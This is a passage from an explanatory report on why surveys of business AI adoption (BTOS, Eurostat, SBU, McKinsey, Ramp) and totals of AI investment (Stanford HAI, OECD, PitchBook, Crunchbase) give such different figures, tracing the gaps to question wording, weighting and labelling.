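In the supplement data from Bonney and colleagues, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms. The survey asked about business functions and workers' tasks separately, and some firms said yes to only one. If a plumbing company's bookkeeper drafts letters with a chatbot, the owner may report that a worker uses AI but not count it as use by the business. An online shop that sets prices with AI software uses AI in a business function, even if no employee uses AI for a task.

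At least 5% of firms therefore reported no AI use in any function even though their workers used it. The real share must be higher, because some of the 18% that reported use in a function reported no use by workers. The share of firms with either kind of use is between 23% and 41%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Even a question about "any" business function leaves respondents to decide whether a colleague's use of a chatbot counts.

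The figures so far count each firm once. Bonney and colleagues also report employment-weighted rates, which give the share of employees who work at firms that use AI. These rates are higher, at 32% instead of 18% and 41% instead of 23%, because large firms are more likely to use AI.

### A truer level or a lost trend

Kharazian had argued for almost a year that the old figures were too low, and he welcomed the change. His main argument is that the old question left out finance, sales and customer service, where AI is used heavily and much American work happens. He rejects the objection that the new wording picks up weaker uses, because he expects AI to affect productivity first in those jobs. His company's data, based on what businesses spend on AI, put adoption at 46.6% in December 2025, though that figure also has problems as a measure of all American businesses.

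Kharazian also wrongly says that the official rate "refused to budge" over the life of the old question. It more than doubled, and Allen calculates that it grew by 68% (3.9 points) in the year to September 2025. An economist at the bureau who had opposed the change said it meant starting again and losing the ability to track growth from 2023 to 2025. Kharazian writes that a new question makes the earlier data practically worthless. This is too strong, because the old series still shows how fast its own measure grew and that this growth sped up, although it can't be compared with later figures.

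The change in the survey question makes it hard to tell whether adoption has accelerated since. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, the new series rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. That gain of 7.3 points in less than eleven months is nearly twice the 3.9 points that the old series gained in its last year, which suggests that adoption sped up. In relative terms, however, the new series grew by 42% and the old one by 68%, which suggests that adoption slowed. The wider question starts from a higher level and picks up more new users each month, and neither comparison can separate this effect from a real change of pace.

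The change in the survey question also affects forecasts. A paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the share of businesses that expected to use AI with the share that did so six months later, TechInformed reports. At the end of 2025, slightly more than 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and a little over 21% were doing so by the second quarter of 2026. Businesses were much less accurate in 2023, when they expected their use to grow by more than a quarter and it grew by 14%. Forecasts made in the summer of 2025 can't be scored properly, because businesses were thinking of AI in production when they made them and the survey covered every function half a year later. Anyone who mistook the seven-point jump for growth would make far worse forecasts, since seven points in two months is a rate of more than 40 points a year.

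A parallel run, in which an agency uses the old and new definitions side by side for a while, would have avoided most of this, but the Census Bureau does not appear to have published one. It could have sent the old question to half of one panel and the new question to the other half. With about 10,000 answers to each, a simple calculation puts the margin of error on the difference at about one percentage point either way, though the survey's weighting would widen it somewhat. One round would therefore have been enough to measure a seven-point break nationally. Reliable figures for each sector would have taken several rounds. Any later attempt to join the two series would need those figures, because a single national adjustment fails at the sector level.

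### A second rewording

The new question was in use for less than a year. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged. The survey's wording did change, however, and since 19 October 2026 the bureau has asked about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI", adding in brackets that this was formerly called artificial intelligence.

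At the same time, the bureau replaced examples of techniques, such as machine learning, with uses a manager might recognise, including data analysis, marketing, customer service and pricing, each with "SI" attached. The new examples could raise the figure by reminding respondents of software they would otherwise have forgotten. The new name could lower it. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and a shop owner who knows that meaning may well answer no.

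So far the total has barely moved. Kent Applied's table gives 24.6% for the last reading under the old name, then 24.2%, and then 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, the latest in the table. The series has often moved that much between readings when the wording stayed the same. But only two of the six panels had seen the new name by then, and two opposite effects could cancel out in the total.

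One sign of confusion is a rise in "do not know" answers. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses now give this answer, up from the 10 to 11% that Allen found at the end of 2025. It adds that nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. The published adoption rate appears to be a share of all answers, including "do not know", so a business that switches from "yes" to "do not know" lowers measured adoption even if it keeps using the same software.

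## Why do surveys put AI adoption anywhere from 9% to 88%?

Even with its wider question, the Census Bureau publishes one of the lowest estimates of AI adoption. Goldschlag compares estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025, which range from 9%, the year's average under the old Census question, to 78%, from a survey of executives. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* (2025), which summarizes the firm's own worldwide survey, gives 88% for the same year.

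Six measures supply most of the figures that journalists and policymakers quote. The Census Bureau runs the BTOS, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of enterprises. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), a monthly panel of executives, and added questions about AI in November 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), individuals answer questions about their own work. McKinsey surveys people at all levels of organisations. Ramp, a corporate-card company, counts the customers that pay for AI rather than running a survey.

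| Measure | What counts as use | AI technologies named | Who answers | Period | Weighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS (US) | AI use "in any of its business functions" | Four examples, such as machine learning | Whoever fills in the firm's form | Past two weeks | Each firm counts once | 18%, December 2025 |
| Eurostat (EU) | Use of at least one technology on a list | Eight | Firms with 10 or more staff | Time of the survey | Each firm counts once | 20%, 2025 |
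| SBU (US) | "Which of the following artificial intelligence technologies, if any, does your business currently use?" | Six, plus "other" | Executives | Now | By number of employees | 78%, November 2025 |
| RPS (US) | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | Generative AI only, with three example products | Workers | Now | Each worker counts once | 41%, November 2025 |
| McKinsey (worldwide) | Regular use in at least one business function | AI in general | Staff at all levels | Now | By the country's share of world GDP | 88%, mid-2025 |
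| Ramp (US) | A payment for an AI product or service | Whatever Ramp classes as AI | Nobody | One month | Each customer counts once | 46.6%, December 2025 |

The table uses 2025 because all six sources have a result for that year, though several have newer figures. The BTOS stood at about 25% in late October 2026, McKinsey's survey reached 89% in mid-2026, and Ramp's index reached 55.9% in September 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* by the investor Benaich (2026).

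The time of year a survey is run can also affect its results. The Bank of England asks British executives about the same list of technologies as the SBU, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year. Eurostat's figures come from the first months of the year, so its 20% may describe a time eight or nine months before the SBU's 78%. That could explain some of the 58-point gap, but not all of it.

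### Counting firms or counting employees

Weighting is the easiest cause to isolate because it changes the total without changing anyone's answer. Allen gives the shares of US firms and US employment in four size classes. The adoption rates below are illustrative, chosen so that the firm-weighted total is near the Census Bureau's 18%.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Assumed adoption | Points added, by firms | Points added, by employment |
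|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% | 16.15 | 4.52 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% | 0.65 | 1.90 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% | 0.48 | 3.10 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% | 0.33 | 20.79 |
| Total | | | | 17.6 | 30.3 |

In this example, the same answers show that about 18% of firms use AI and that about 30% of employees work at firms that use it. Large firms barely affect the first figure because fewer than one firm in a hundred has 250 or more employees, but they account for two-thirds of the second. Both figures are close to the 18% and 32% that Bonney and colleagues found in the BTOS supplement.

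Weighting by employment can raise 18% to about 32%, which accounts for about 14 of the 60 points between the BTOS and the SBU. Even if every firm with at least 250 employees used AI, the employment-weighted total in the example would reach only 66%, still short of 78%, as long as smaller firms kept the rates in the table. Allen's view that differences in samples and units of analysis are the most important source of variation between the surveys therefore seems too strong for this gap.

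The SBU's panel heavily overrepresents large firms, but that isn't enough to explain the gap between the surveys. Firms with 250 or more employees supply 27% of its respondents. Applying the adoption rates in the table to the panel's mix of firm sizes would give an unweighted adoption rate of about 27%, while the SBU's actual unweighted rate is 69.4%. Firms of a similar size must be answering the two surveys very differently.

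The share of firms that use AI and the share of workers employed at those firms also don't keep a constant ratio, so no fixed multiplier converts one into the other. Yotzov and colleagues cite studies of a 2019 Census survey in which 3% of firms used AI but 13% of workers were at such firms, a ratio of more than four. In the BTOS of February 2024, the figures were 5% and 9%, a ratio below two. AI use was probably more concentrated in large companies before anyone with a web browser could use a chatbot.

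### Asking workers instead of firms

In the RPS, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the Census data, where the employment-weighted rate is 32%. If a firm counted as a user whenever anyone there used AI for work, the employment-weighted rate would be at least as high as the share of workers who use AI, because all of those workers would be employed by AI-using firms. The Census rate is lower even though its question covers all AI, not just generative AI.

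Part of the discrepancy may come from coverage, because a household survey includes government employees and a business survey does not. The rest arises because either the RPS attracts too many AI users or BTOS respondents leave out much of their colleagues' AI use. A separate question in the BTOS supplement about workers' tasks gave 41% when weighted by employment, the same as the RPS. The two figures would be consistent only if practically every employee of an AI-using firm used AI, which is unlikely.

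Allen doubts that "shadow AI", meaning use that management doesn't know about, still explains much of the difference between surveys, since executives in the SBU report such high rates. This is a fair argument about those executives, but the people who fill in the Census form may know less, or may not count an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the business.

Surveys of workers also disagree with one another. Goldschlag reports that the polling organisation Pew Research found 21% of workers using AI at work in 2025, about half the RPS figure. Pew asked people how much of their work they did with AI and offered answers from "all" to "none", with "not much" in between. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy an email twice a month would say yes to the RPS but could well answer "not much" to Pew.

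Adoption rates depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In the RPS, 40.7% of all workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35.2% had done so at least once in the previous week, and 12% had done so every day that week. Counting only those who used it in the previous week therefore removes about an eighth of users, while counting only daily users removes 70%.

### One question or a list of technologies

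When a survey asks one general question about AI use, respondents must decide for themselves which of their firm's software counts as AI. If the survey lists AI technologies instead, they only have to recognise the ones their firm uses, and ticking one is enough to count the firm as an AI user.

The SBU's list consists of machine learning for data processing, image processing with machine learning, text generation with large language models, visual content creation, robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other". In the US results, 54% of employment was at firms that used text generation and 78% at firms that used anything on the list, so the other items added 24 points. Some of those points may not reflect AI. For example, a car plant whose welding robots repeat a fixed program could truthfully tick "robotics", though the European Commission would not count those robots as AI. But most of the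 24 points probably come from real machine learning and image tools, because only 9% of firms across the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues studied ticked robotics and 3% ticked autonomous vehicles.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a post by five economists, three of whom run the RPS, is the most direct attempt to measure how much AI use firms would report if asked a wider question. Surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms showed the opposite. The economists suspected that the old Census question caused this mismatch because it covered only the production of goods and services.

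Eurostat asks firms that use AI what they use it for, so its data show how many AI users a survey misses if it asks only about production. Among AI-using firms in the EU, 21% used it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales, 31% in organising business processes and 23% in accounting. On average, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was five times the share using it for production. In early 2025, about 7% of US firms said they used AI in production. Economists applied the European relationship to that figure and estimated that 34% of US firms used AI for any purpose, about the same share as in the Netherlands.

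In November 2025, the Census Bureau widened its question from AI use in production to AI use for any purpose, and the result was 17%, half the estimate. The shortfall is larger if the projection starts from the last reading under the old question, 10%, which would imply 45.4% for any purpose.

The economists consider two reasons why the Eurostat and BTOS rates differ. One is that Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff, but leaving those firms out of the BTOS makes little difference to its rate. They think the question format matters more, because Eurostat names eight technologies while the BTOS asks one question with a few examples. The BTOS supplements, which asked about more technologies or more functions, found higher rates.

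The multiplier of five is also open to doubt. Eurostat lists "production or service processes" as one of seven purposes for using AI, so an advertising agency in Lyon that uses AI to write slogans can tick marketing and leave production blank. An American agency doing the same could reasonably have answered yes to the old Census question. The American 7% therefore probably included uses that European firms recorded under other headings, and multiplying it by five counts some of them twice. That would make 34% too high, but the true figure could still be well above 17%, since the share of US firms with AI in either a business function or a worker's tasks is between 23% and 41%.

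Surveys that ask about a list of technologies can also disagree. The German central bank put the SBU's list to German firms and got an adoption rate of 65%, weighted by employment. Eurostat also used a list, but the highest rate for any country in its 2025 results was Denmark's 42.0%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The list format therefore can't explain the difference.

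### Eurostat's eighth technology

A list can itself change from one year to the next. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) describes the 2021 survey, in which 8% of firms used at least one of seven technologies:

- analysing written language;
- speech recognition;
- generating written or spoken language;
- recognising objects or people in images;
- machine learning for data analysis;
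- automating workflows or assisting decisions;
- machines that move autonomously.

In 2025 Eurostat added an eighth AI technology, the generation of pictures, video and audio. Total adoption rose that year from 13.5% to 19.95%, according to Cyprus Mail.

The new item was the second most ticked, at 9.5% of firms, behind the analysis of written language at 11.8%. But it raises the total only when a firm ticks it and none of the other seven items. If every firm that generated pictures also used another listed technology, the new item added nothing. It can have added at most about 8 points, because the seven old items together must have reached at least the 11.8% of firms that used text analysis. That maximum is larger than the whole rise, so the published totals are compatible with the new item explaining none of the increase or all of it.

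Growth in the old items makes the second extreme unlikely. According to the Sofia Globe's news report *Eurostat*, text analysis gained 4.9 points in the year and language generation 3.4. These items grew by 71% and 63%, while the total grew by 48%. Some of that growth must come from firms that already used AI and took up more kinds of it, but it would be odd if none came from new users. If one in five firms that ticked the new item ticked nothing else, the item would have added 1.9 points, a little under a third of the rise.

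Eurostat could settle the matter by recounting the 2025 answers without the eighth item, because firms answer each item separately. It is unclear whether Eurostat marked 2025 as a series break. Both news reports compare 2025 directly with 2024, and *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, a page on the EU's open-data portal data.europa.eu, reports that business use more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

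The list has since changed again. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025), which sets the questions for 2026, extends the item on generating language to programming code. This gives software companies that use AI only to write code an obvious box to tick, which they lacked before. The effect on the total is probably small, as few firms will use AI only for code.

Eurostat's survey also leaves out banks and insurers. In the BTOS, about 30% of American finance firms use AI, one of the highest rates of any sector, so the EU figure would probably be a little higher if it included finance.

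### McKinsey's definitions

McKinsey's chart of AI use, the longest series of the six, starts in 2017 and shows a rise from 20% to 88% in eight years. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) gives the chart's definitions in a footnote.

| Years | What McKinsey counted as AI use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI in a core part of the business, or at scale | 20% |
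| 2018–2019 | At least one AI capability embedded in processes or products | 47%, then 58% |
| 2020–2024 | AI adopted in at least one function | Between 50% and 78% |
| 2025–2026 | AI in regular use in at least one function | 88%, then 89% |

The share of companies reporting AI adoption in McKinsey's survey rose by 27 points when McKinsey dropped the requirement that AI be central or at scale. It fell by eight points when the survey began asking whether companies had adopted AI in a function, rather than whether they had embedded an AI capability. The effects of these changes can't be separated from real changes in adoption in those years, but the 27-point rise is larger than any yearly gain since, including those after ChatGPT's release.

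The effect of the 2025 change is harder to guess. "Regular use" sounds stricter than "adopted", which would make the ten-point rise from 2024 an underestimate. But "adopted" implies a decision by the company, while "regular use" might mean only that several people in marketing use a chatbot all day. A respondent who read the terms that way could answer no in 2024 and yes in 2025 even if nothing in the office had changed, which would overstate the rise.

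The 2026 edition allows a rough comparison with the original definition. Among organisations using AI, 44% say they are scaling it across the enterprise, or about 39% of all respondents. "Scaling" differs from the 2017 wording but is much closer to it than "regular use in at least one function". On that basis, AI use has roughly doubled since 2017, while the headline figure has more than quadrupled.

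McKinsey's respondents differ from those in the other surveys as much as the definitions do. The 2026 edition has 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36% of them work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey adjusts for each country's share of the world economy, but this doesn't correct for company size or for any tendency of people interested in AI to answer a survey about it. People who use AI in their own jobs will rarely say that their organisation doesn't use it, and at least 1,490 of the respondents (87%) use it in theirs, about twice the rate among American workers in the RPS six months earlier.

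The definition stayed the same between 2025 and 2026, and 552 people answered both times, so that one comparison, which shows a gain of one percentage point, is sound. The figure is already close to 90%, so the question can't measure much more growth.

### Counting payments

Ramp's index counts a business as an AI user in any month that Ramp sees it pay for an AI product or service, so the result doesn't depend on what survey respondents understand by AI. By this measure, adoption rose from 6.6% at the start of 2023 to 26% in January 2025 and 48% in February 2026, according to Goldschlag.

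Ramp's index both overcounts and undercounts adopters. A company of 300 people counts as an adopter if it pays for one employee's monthly subscription. The index misses companies whose staff use free chatbots or whose accounting software includes machine learning at no extra charge. Ramp also has to decide which vendors sell AI, so the index still depends on a definition, though the same one applies to every customer.

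The main weakness of Ramp's index is its sample. It covers more than 85,000 businesses, but all of them chose Ramp, a financial technology company, to manage their spending, and Goldschlag argues that the index can't show national trends without proper reweighting. It can still show that, in a large group of American firms, the share paying for AI rose from very few to about half of them within three years. Changes in how surveys are done or executives' optimism could not have produced that rise.

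### Who answers, and the wish to look modern

Weighting explains about 14 points of the 60-point gap between the BTOS and the SBU. The items on the SBU's list other than text generation explain at most 24, which leaves at least 22. Some of the remainder may come from naming language models on the form, which prompts people to remember using a chatbot, and some from differences in who answers the surveys.

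Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives know best what their firms do. A Census questionnaire may go to a junior employee who has never heard of the forecasting software another department uses. The SBU also has the advantage that Atlanta Fed staff verify who its respondents are and don't pay them. One study that Yotzov and colleagues cite found that impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups.

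The evidence suggests that who answers the survey has a limited effect on the reported adoption rate. Bonney and colleagues compared Census respondents of different ranks, from owners to administrative staff, and Goldschlag interprets their results as showing that rank explains only a modest difference. The owner probably fills in the form at a six-person firm, yet small firms in the BTOS still report about 18% adoption. Uncertain respondents can't close the gap either. Even if the 10 to 11% of businesses that answered "do not know" at the end of 2025 had all been using AI, the BTOS rate would have been only about 29%.

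Selection is a more likely cause. The SBU's 1,032 responses to its AI questions came from executives who join an unpaid panel and keep answering every month. To show that the panel is representative, Yotzov and colleagues plot its reported sales and employment growth against ten years of national statistics, and the two move together. But they first adjusted the survey data to have the same average and variability as the national series, so the charts show that the panel's good and bad years coincide with the economy's, not that its firms are typical. The charts also don't test the answers about AI.

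British estimates vary in a similar way. Yotzov and colleagues cite 9% from an official survey in 2023, 25% from a business lobby's 2024 survey that counted specific investments in AI, and 49% from the Institute of Directors, a membership body, in 2025. The surveys asked different questions in different years, so the choice of respondents can't explain the whole increase. Still, the lowest figure comes from official statisticians, as in the United States.

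Allen suggests that respondents may say what they think will make them look good. In the first year or two after ChatGPT's release, companies worried about security, so a manager might have preferred not to mention AI. More recently, senior leaders may feel pressure to show that they are using it to cut costs. If so, the bias has reversed, and part of the measured growth since 2023 comes from a change in what people are willing to admit.

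The executives' other answers are evidence against the idea that they greatly exaggerate their AI use to look modern. In the same SBU survey, 89% of US executives said that AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years, and 91% said that it had not affected productivity. People who exaggerate to look modern would presumably claim some results too. Similarly, 89% of McKinsey's respondents report regular use, but only 37% attribute any operating profit to it. It is easier to say "we use AI" than to claim a gain in sales per employee, though, so the wish to look modern may still inflate reported use without inflating reported results.

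Payment records could help check survey answers about AI use. Goldschlag proposes that AI companies give statistical agencies data on which businesses buy their services. The agencies could match this data to their own records under existing privacy rules. If they also matched it to survey answers, they could count the firms that pay for AI but say they don't use it, and the firms that say they use it but don't pay for it.

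## What is included in figures for AI investment?

Investment totals add up money that somebody paid, unlike adoption surveys, but one widely quoted worldwide total for 2025 is more than double another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics, puts the total at $581.7 billion. The start-up database Crunchbase puts it at $211 billion, as reported in TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026).

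"AI investment" can refer to three kinds of spending. Venture and private funding is what investors pay for shares in private companies that a database labels as AI companies. Crunchbase's $211 billion figure is of this kind. Corporate investment, as Stanford HAI uses the term, adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. Capital spending is what companies pay for data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets. Most of it comes from large firms such as Microsoft, which don't need venture capital.

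The same money can be counted in more than one kind of investment. OpenAI raised $40 billion from investors in 2025, which counts toward the first two totals. OpenAI spends heavily on renting computers, and the cloud companies that own them buy more chips, which count toward the third. Adding the three totals together therefore counts some dollars twice.

Valuations often appear beside investment figures, but they are not investment. The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), from a financial data company and the US venture capital association, puts the market value of AI companies at $3.3 trillion, which is the sum of their latest valuations. An investor who pays $1 billion for 5% of a company values it at $20 billion but has invested only $1 billion.

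### How a company gets the label

Funding databases classify companies as AI, rather than tracking how much of each investment goes to AI. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), a study of AI funding in Europe, compares their methods. Crunchbase relies on tags that companies choose for themselves, which makes it the most vulnerable to AI washing. PitchBook's own analysts classify companies, and Dealroom combines companies' self-descriptions with its own categories and AI-assisted sorting.

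Stanford HAI gets its figures from Quid, an analytics company. According to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2025), Quid searches for keywords in company descriptions and on websites, using data from the databases Crunchbase and Capital IQ. The count of private funding covers companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

The OECD uses data from Preqin, another private supplier. Its methodological note, *Preqin data*, defines an AI start-up as a private company that develops AI systems or whose products "rely significantly" on them. In practice the OECD picks companies by Preqin's categories and by an automatic search of their descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles". This search doesn't test whether a product relies significantly on AI. It would include a company that sells simple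 sales forecasts as "predictive analytics". It would also miss a company whose product runs on a neural network but is described only as offering "faster insurance claims", unless Preqin had put the company in an AI category.

The OECD has a second list of keywords for generative AI, including "text generation" and "chat gpt". The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts 2025 funding for generative AI companies at $35.3 billion, while Stanford HAI puts it at $170.9 billion. The OECD's total can't include all of OpenAI's $40 billion round, which is larger. The most likely reason is that the largest developers describe themselves in broader terms than those on the list, so the OECD counts them as AI companies but not as generative AI companies.

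Once a database classifies a company as AI, it counts the company's entire funding round as AI investment. An investor buys a share of the whole company, and the record of the deal shows only one amount. Outsiders rarely know how much of the money will go to AI, and the company may not have decided.

### Four totals for 2025

| Source | Money counted | Who or what applies the AI label | World | United States |
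|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI (Quid data) | Private funding, including venture capital and private equity | Keywords in descriptions and on websites | $344.7 billion | $285.9 billion |
| OECD (Preqin data) | Venture capital, without mergers or sales between investors | Database categories and keywords | $258.7 billion | $194 billion |
| PitchBook | Venture capital | Analysts | $243.9 billion | about $209 billion |
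| Crunchbase | Funding raised by AI companies | Largely the companies themselves | $211 billion | $166 billion |

PitchBook's world total comes from its *Access AI/ML Investment Landscape*. PitchBook's US figure is calculated from NVCA (2026), which reports that AI accounted for 65.4% of the $320 billion in US venture deals.

Stanford HAI's total for American AI investment is 72% higher than Crunchbase's. Some of the difference must come from private equity, which Stanford HAI includes. Records missing from Crunchbase are a less convincing explanation, since Quid, which supplies Stanford HAI's investment data, draws on Crunchbase.

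Even a single data provider can publish different figures for AI investment. GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments* reports an early analysis by PitchBook and the NVCA in which AI took 52.7% of $512 billion, or about $270 billion. That is $26 billion more than PitchBook's other figure. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) gives the lowest estimate of AI's share of global venture capital, "more than a quarter", compared with the OECD's 61%. The totals behind these percentages also differ, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap, so Bain must be using a much narrower definition of an AI company.

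The sources also disagree about growth. Between 2023 and 2025, AI funding more than tripled according to Crunchbase and Stanford HAI, but only doubled according to the OECD. In the OECD's data, funding in 2025 barely passed the previous peak of 2021 ($258.7 billion against $257.3 billion), while in Stanford HAI's data it was well over twice the 2021 level. How much bigger the current boom is than the last one depends on which source's list of companies one uses.

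Comparisons between countries also depend on the source. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in the United States at 23 times China's, while the OECD's figures give a ratio of 14. For the United Kingdom, Stanford HAI reports $5.9 billion and the OECD $13.8 billion. Three British deals in the OECD's data total $6.7 billion, more than Stanford HAI's UK total, so Stanford HAI's data supplier, Quid, must have left out at least part of this money or counted it elsewhere.

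Large deals dominate all these totals. In the OECD's data, deals above $100 million made up 73% of the money, and the five largest deals made up about a quarter. Doubtfully labeling one very large deal as AI can therefore change a total by billions of dollars.

### One payments company under three rules

Suppose that nine start-ups that work only on AI raise $100 million each. In the same year, a payments company raises $1 billion. Its one AI product, a fraud detector, brings in a tenth of its revenue. The year before, AI start-ups raised $800 million in total and the payments company raised nothing.

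| Rule | Payments company's share | Year's total | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count any company that mentions AI | $1,000 million | $1,900 million | 138% |
| Count a company only if AI is central to what it sells | $0 | $900 million | 13% |
| Count the share of the business that is AI | $100 million | $1,000 million | 25% |

The first rule is similar to a keyword search, and the second is similar to the test MMC Ventures applied to European start-ups. The third seems the fairest, but companies seldom publish their AI revenue, and the share of revenue from AI may differ from the share of new investment spent on it. If the payments company plans to spend half of the new money on AI, $500 million should be counted, which makes the total $1,400 million.

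Stanford HAI's breakdown of private funding by area gives a rough idea of how much of the money is hard to classify as AI or non-AI. Financial technology accounted for only $6.5 billion in 2025, under 2% of the total. Data management and the "Internet of things" (connected devices) are just as ambiguous and together received $46.2 billion, or 13%. The largest area, at $143.2 billion, covers AI models, infrastructure, research and governance, and few people would dispute that most of it is AI.

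### What mergers add

Stanford HAI's total of $581.7 billion for AI investment in 2025 includes $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions. The OECD leaves these out of its venture capital figures because the money goes from one investor to another and doesn't help a start-up to develop. When a large company buys an AI firm for $5 billion, the money goes to the sellers, and the firm may have no more to spend on research than before.

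Merger totals also depend on which companies count as AI companies, and each purchase price covers everything the company does. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) listed the largest deals of 2022. The biggest was the $19.8 billion purchase of Nuance, which makes speech recognition software and would count as an AI company under most definitions. Next came Citrix, which sells remote-work software, at $17.2 billion, and the antivirus company Avast at $8.0 billion. The home security company Vivint was fifth. Quid's list of focus areas for Citrix, Avast and Vivint doesn't mention AI, though they may well have used some. Together these three deals made up $30.7 billion, or 16% of all corporate AI investment that year.

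Similarly, the largest private AI funding round of 2022 went to GAC Aion, a Chinese electric car maker. A Saudi food delivery company had one of the five largest AI public offerings.

### How the past keeps changing

Stanford HAI republishes its whole series each year, and the figures for earlier years have often changed. The table shows global corporate AI investment in billions of dollars, as each edition reported it.

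| Edition | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 276.1 | 189.6 | | | |
| 2024 | 337.4 | 235.0 | 189.2 | | |
| 2025 | 360.7 | 253.3 | 201.0 | 252.3 | |
| 2026 | 360.7 | 253.3 | 201.0 | 253.0 | 581.7 |

The figure for 2022 grew by a third, or $63.7 billion, within two years of its first publication, and mergers accounted for about $38 billion of the increase. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) explains that Quid constantly adds companies to its database, which can raise the figures for earlier years. Its recall, in the sense used in the first section, has improved. Relabelling may also have raised the 2022 figure if Quid searches current websites, because it would then count money that companies raised before they adopted the AI label.

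The revisions have had little effect on growth rates within an edition. The drop from 2021 to 2022 was 31% in the 2023 edition and is 30% now, because the revisions raised the figures for both years by similar proportions. Comparing figures from different editions can mislead. The first figure for 2022 was $189.6 billion and the first for 2023 was $189.2 billion, which suggests almost no change, but the 2024 edition, using revised data for 2022, shows a fall of about a fifth. The same mistake can also make investment appear to grow. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives $252.3 billion for 2024, which is 33% above the first figure for 2022, but that same edition shows the two years as almost equal.

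The figures for 2021 to 2023 did not change in the 2026 edition, and the 2024 figure rose by only 0.3%. Either Quid's coverage of those years is now nearly complete or Quid no longer looks that far back for deals. The OECD warns that Preqin, too, often adds deals retroactively, especially small ones.

### Capital spending has no AI line

Companies report capital spending as a single total or in broad categories, and AI is not usually one of them. Amazon's total includes warehouses as well as data centres. The same data centre may run language models and store photographs, and its owner can move servers between the two. Analysts who describe the spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as AI investment are assuming that AI accounts for most of it, or at least most of its growth, which is plausible but not shown in the accounts.

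Official statistics don't separate out AI either. Statistical agencies sort businesses by standard industry codes, and *New Approaches to Characterize Industries*, a volume from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, observes that AI is not a distinct industry. The North American codes put software publishers in the same group as publishers of newspapers, books and magazines. A company that trains models might appear under software, research or data processing, while a bank that builds its own models appears under banking.

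National accounts, the statistics used to calculate gross domestic product (GDP), divide investment by type of asset, such as buildings, equipment, software and research. Much AI use doesn't appear as investment. A firm's monthly chatbot subscription, for example, is a running cost. Firms also write off most of what they spend on building models and preparing data, according to Brookings' *Counting AI*, so these assets don't enter the measured capital stock. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) remark in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, that researchers know far more about how businesses use AI than about how much of it the economy produces.

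Analysts use proxies for AI investment, usually some combination of software, computers and other information equipment, and data centre construction. Each is too broad, since software includes payroll programs and information equipment includes office laptops and medical instruments. Together they are also too narrow, because they leave out power plants built to supply data centres.

In 2025, the OECD and the European Commission tried another method, which estimates what share of each kind of spending is AI. *Measuring AI investment*, an OECD summary, lists these shares, called intensity coefficients. For computer equipment and software, the coefficient is the share of a country's information technology patents that are AI patents. For corporate training, branding and design, it is AI's share of all patents. If 5% of a country's patents were for AI, the method would count 5% of its companies'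 spending on branding as AI investment. There is no obvious reason why a soft drink company's advertising, for example, should follow the national patent mix. Any error in counting AI patents also carries over into the investment estimates.

This method puts AI investment in the EU at €257 billion for 2023, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. Spending on skills, such as the pay of IT specialists and university teachers, makes up 41% of the central estimate. The OECD counted $123.6 billion of venture capital for AI companies worldwide that year. The EU had set itself a target of €20 billion a year by 2030. *What gets measured gets managed*, an OECD post, concludes that Europe had "largely met" this target by 2023, but the estimate is almost 13 times the target. The people who set the target probably had a narrower kind of spending in mind.

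The EU's own spending on AI is also hard to total. Open Future found that some EU databases have an AI tag, others have only a broader category, and several can be searched only by keyword. In 2024, the European Court of Auditors recommended a common way of tagging AI projects, but the Commission did not accept the recommendation.

### How much US growth came from AI?

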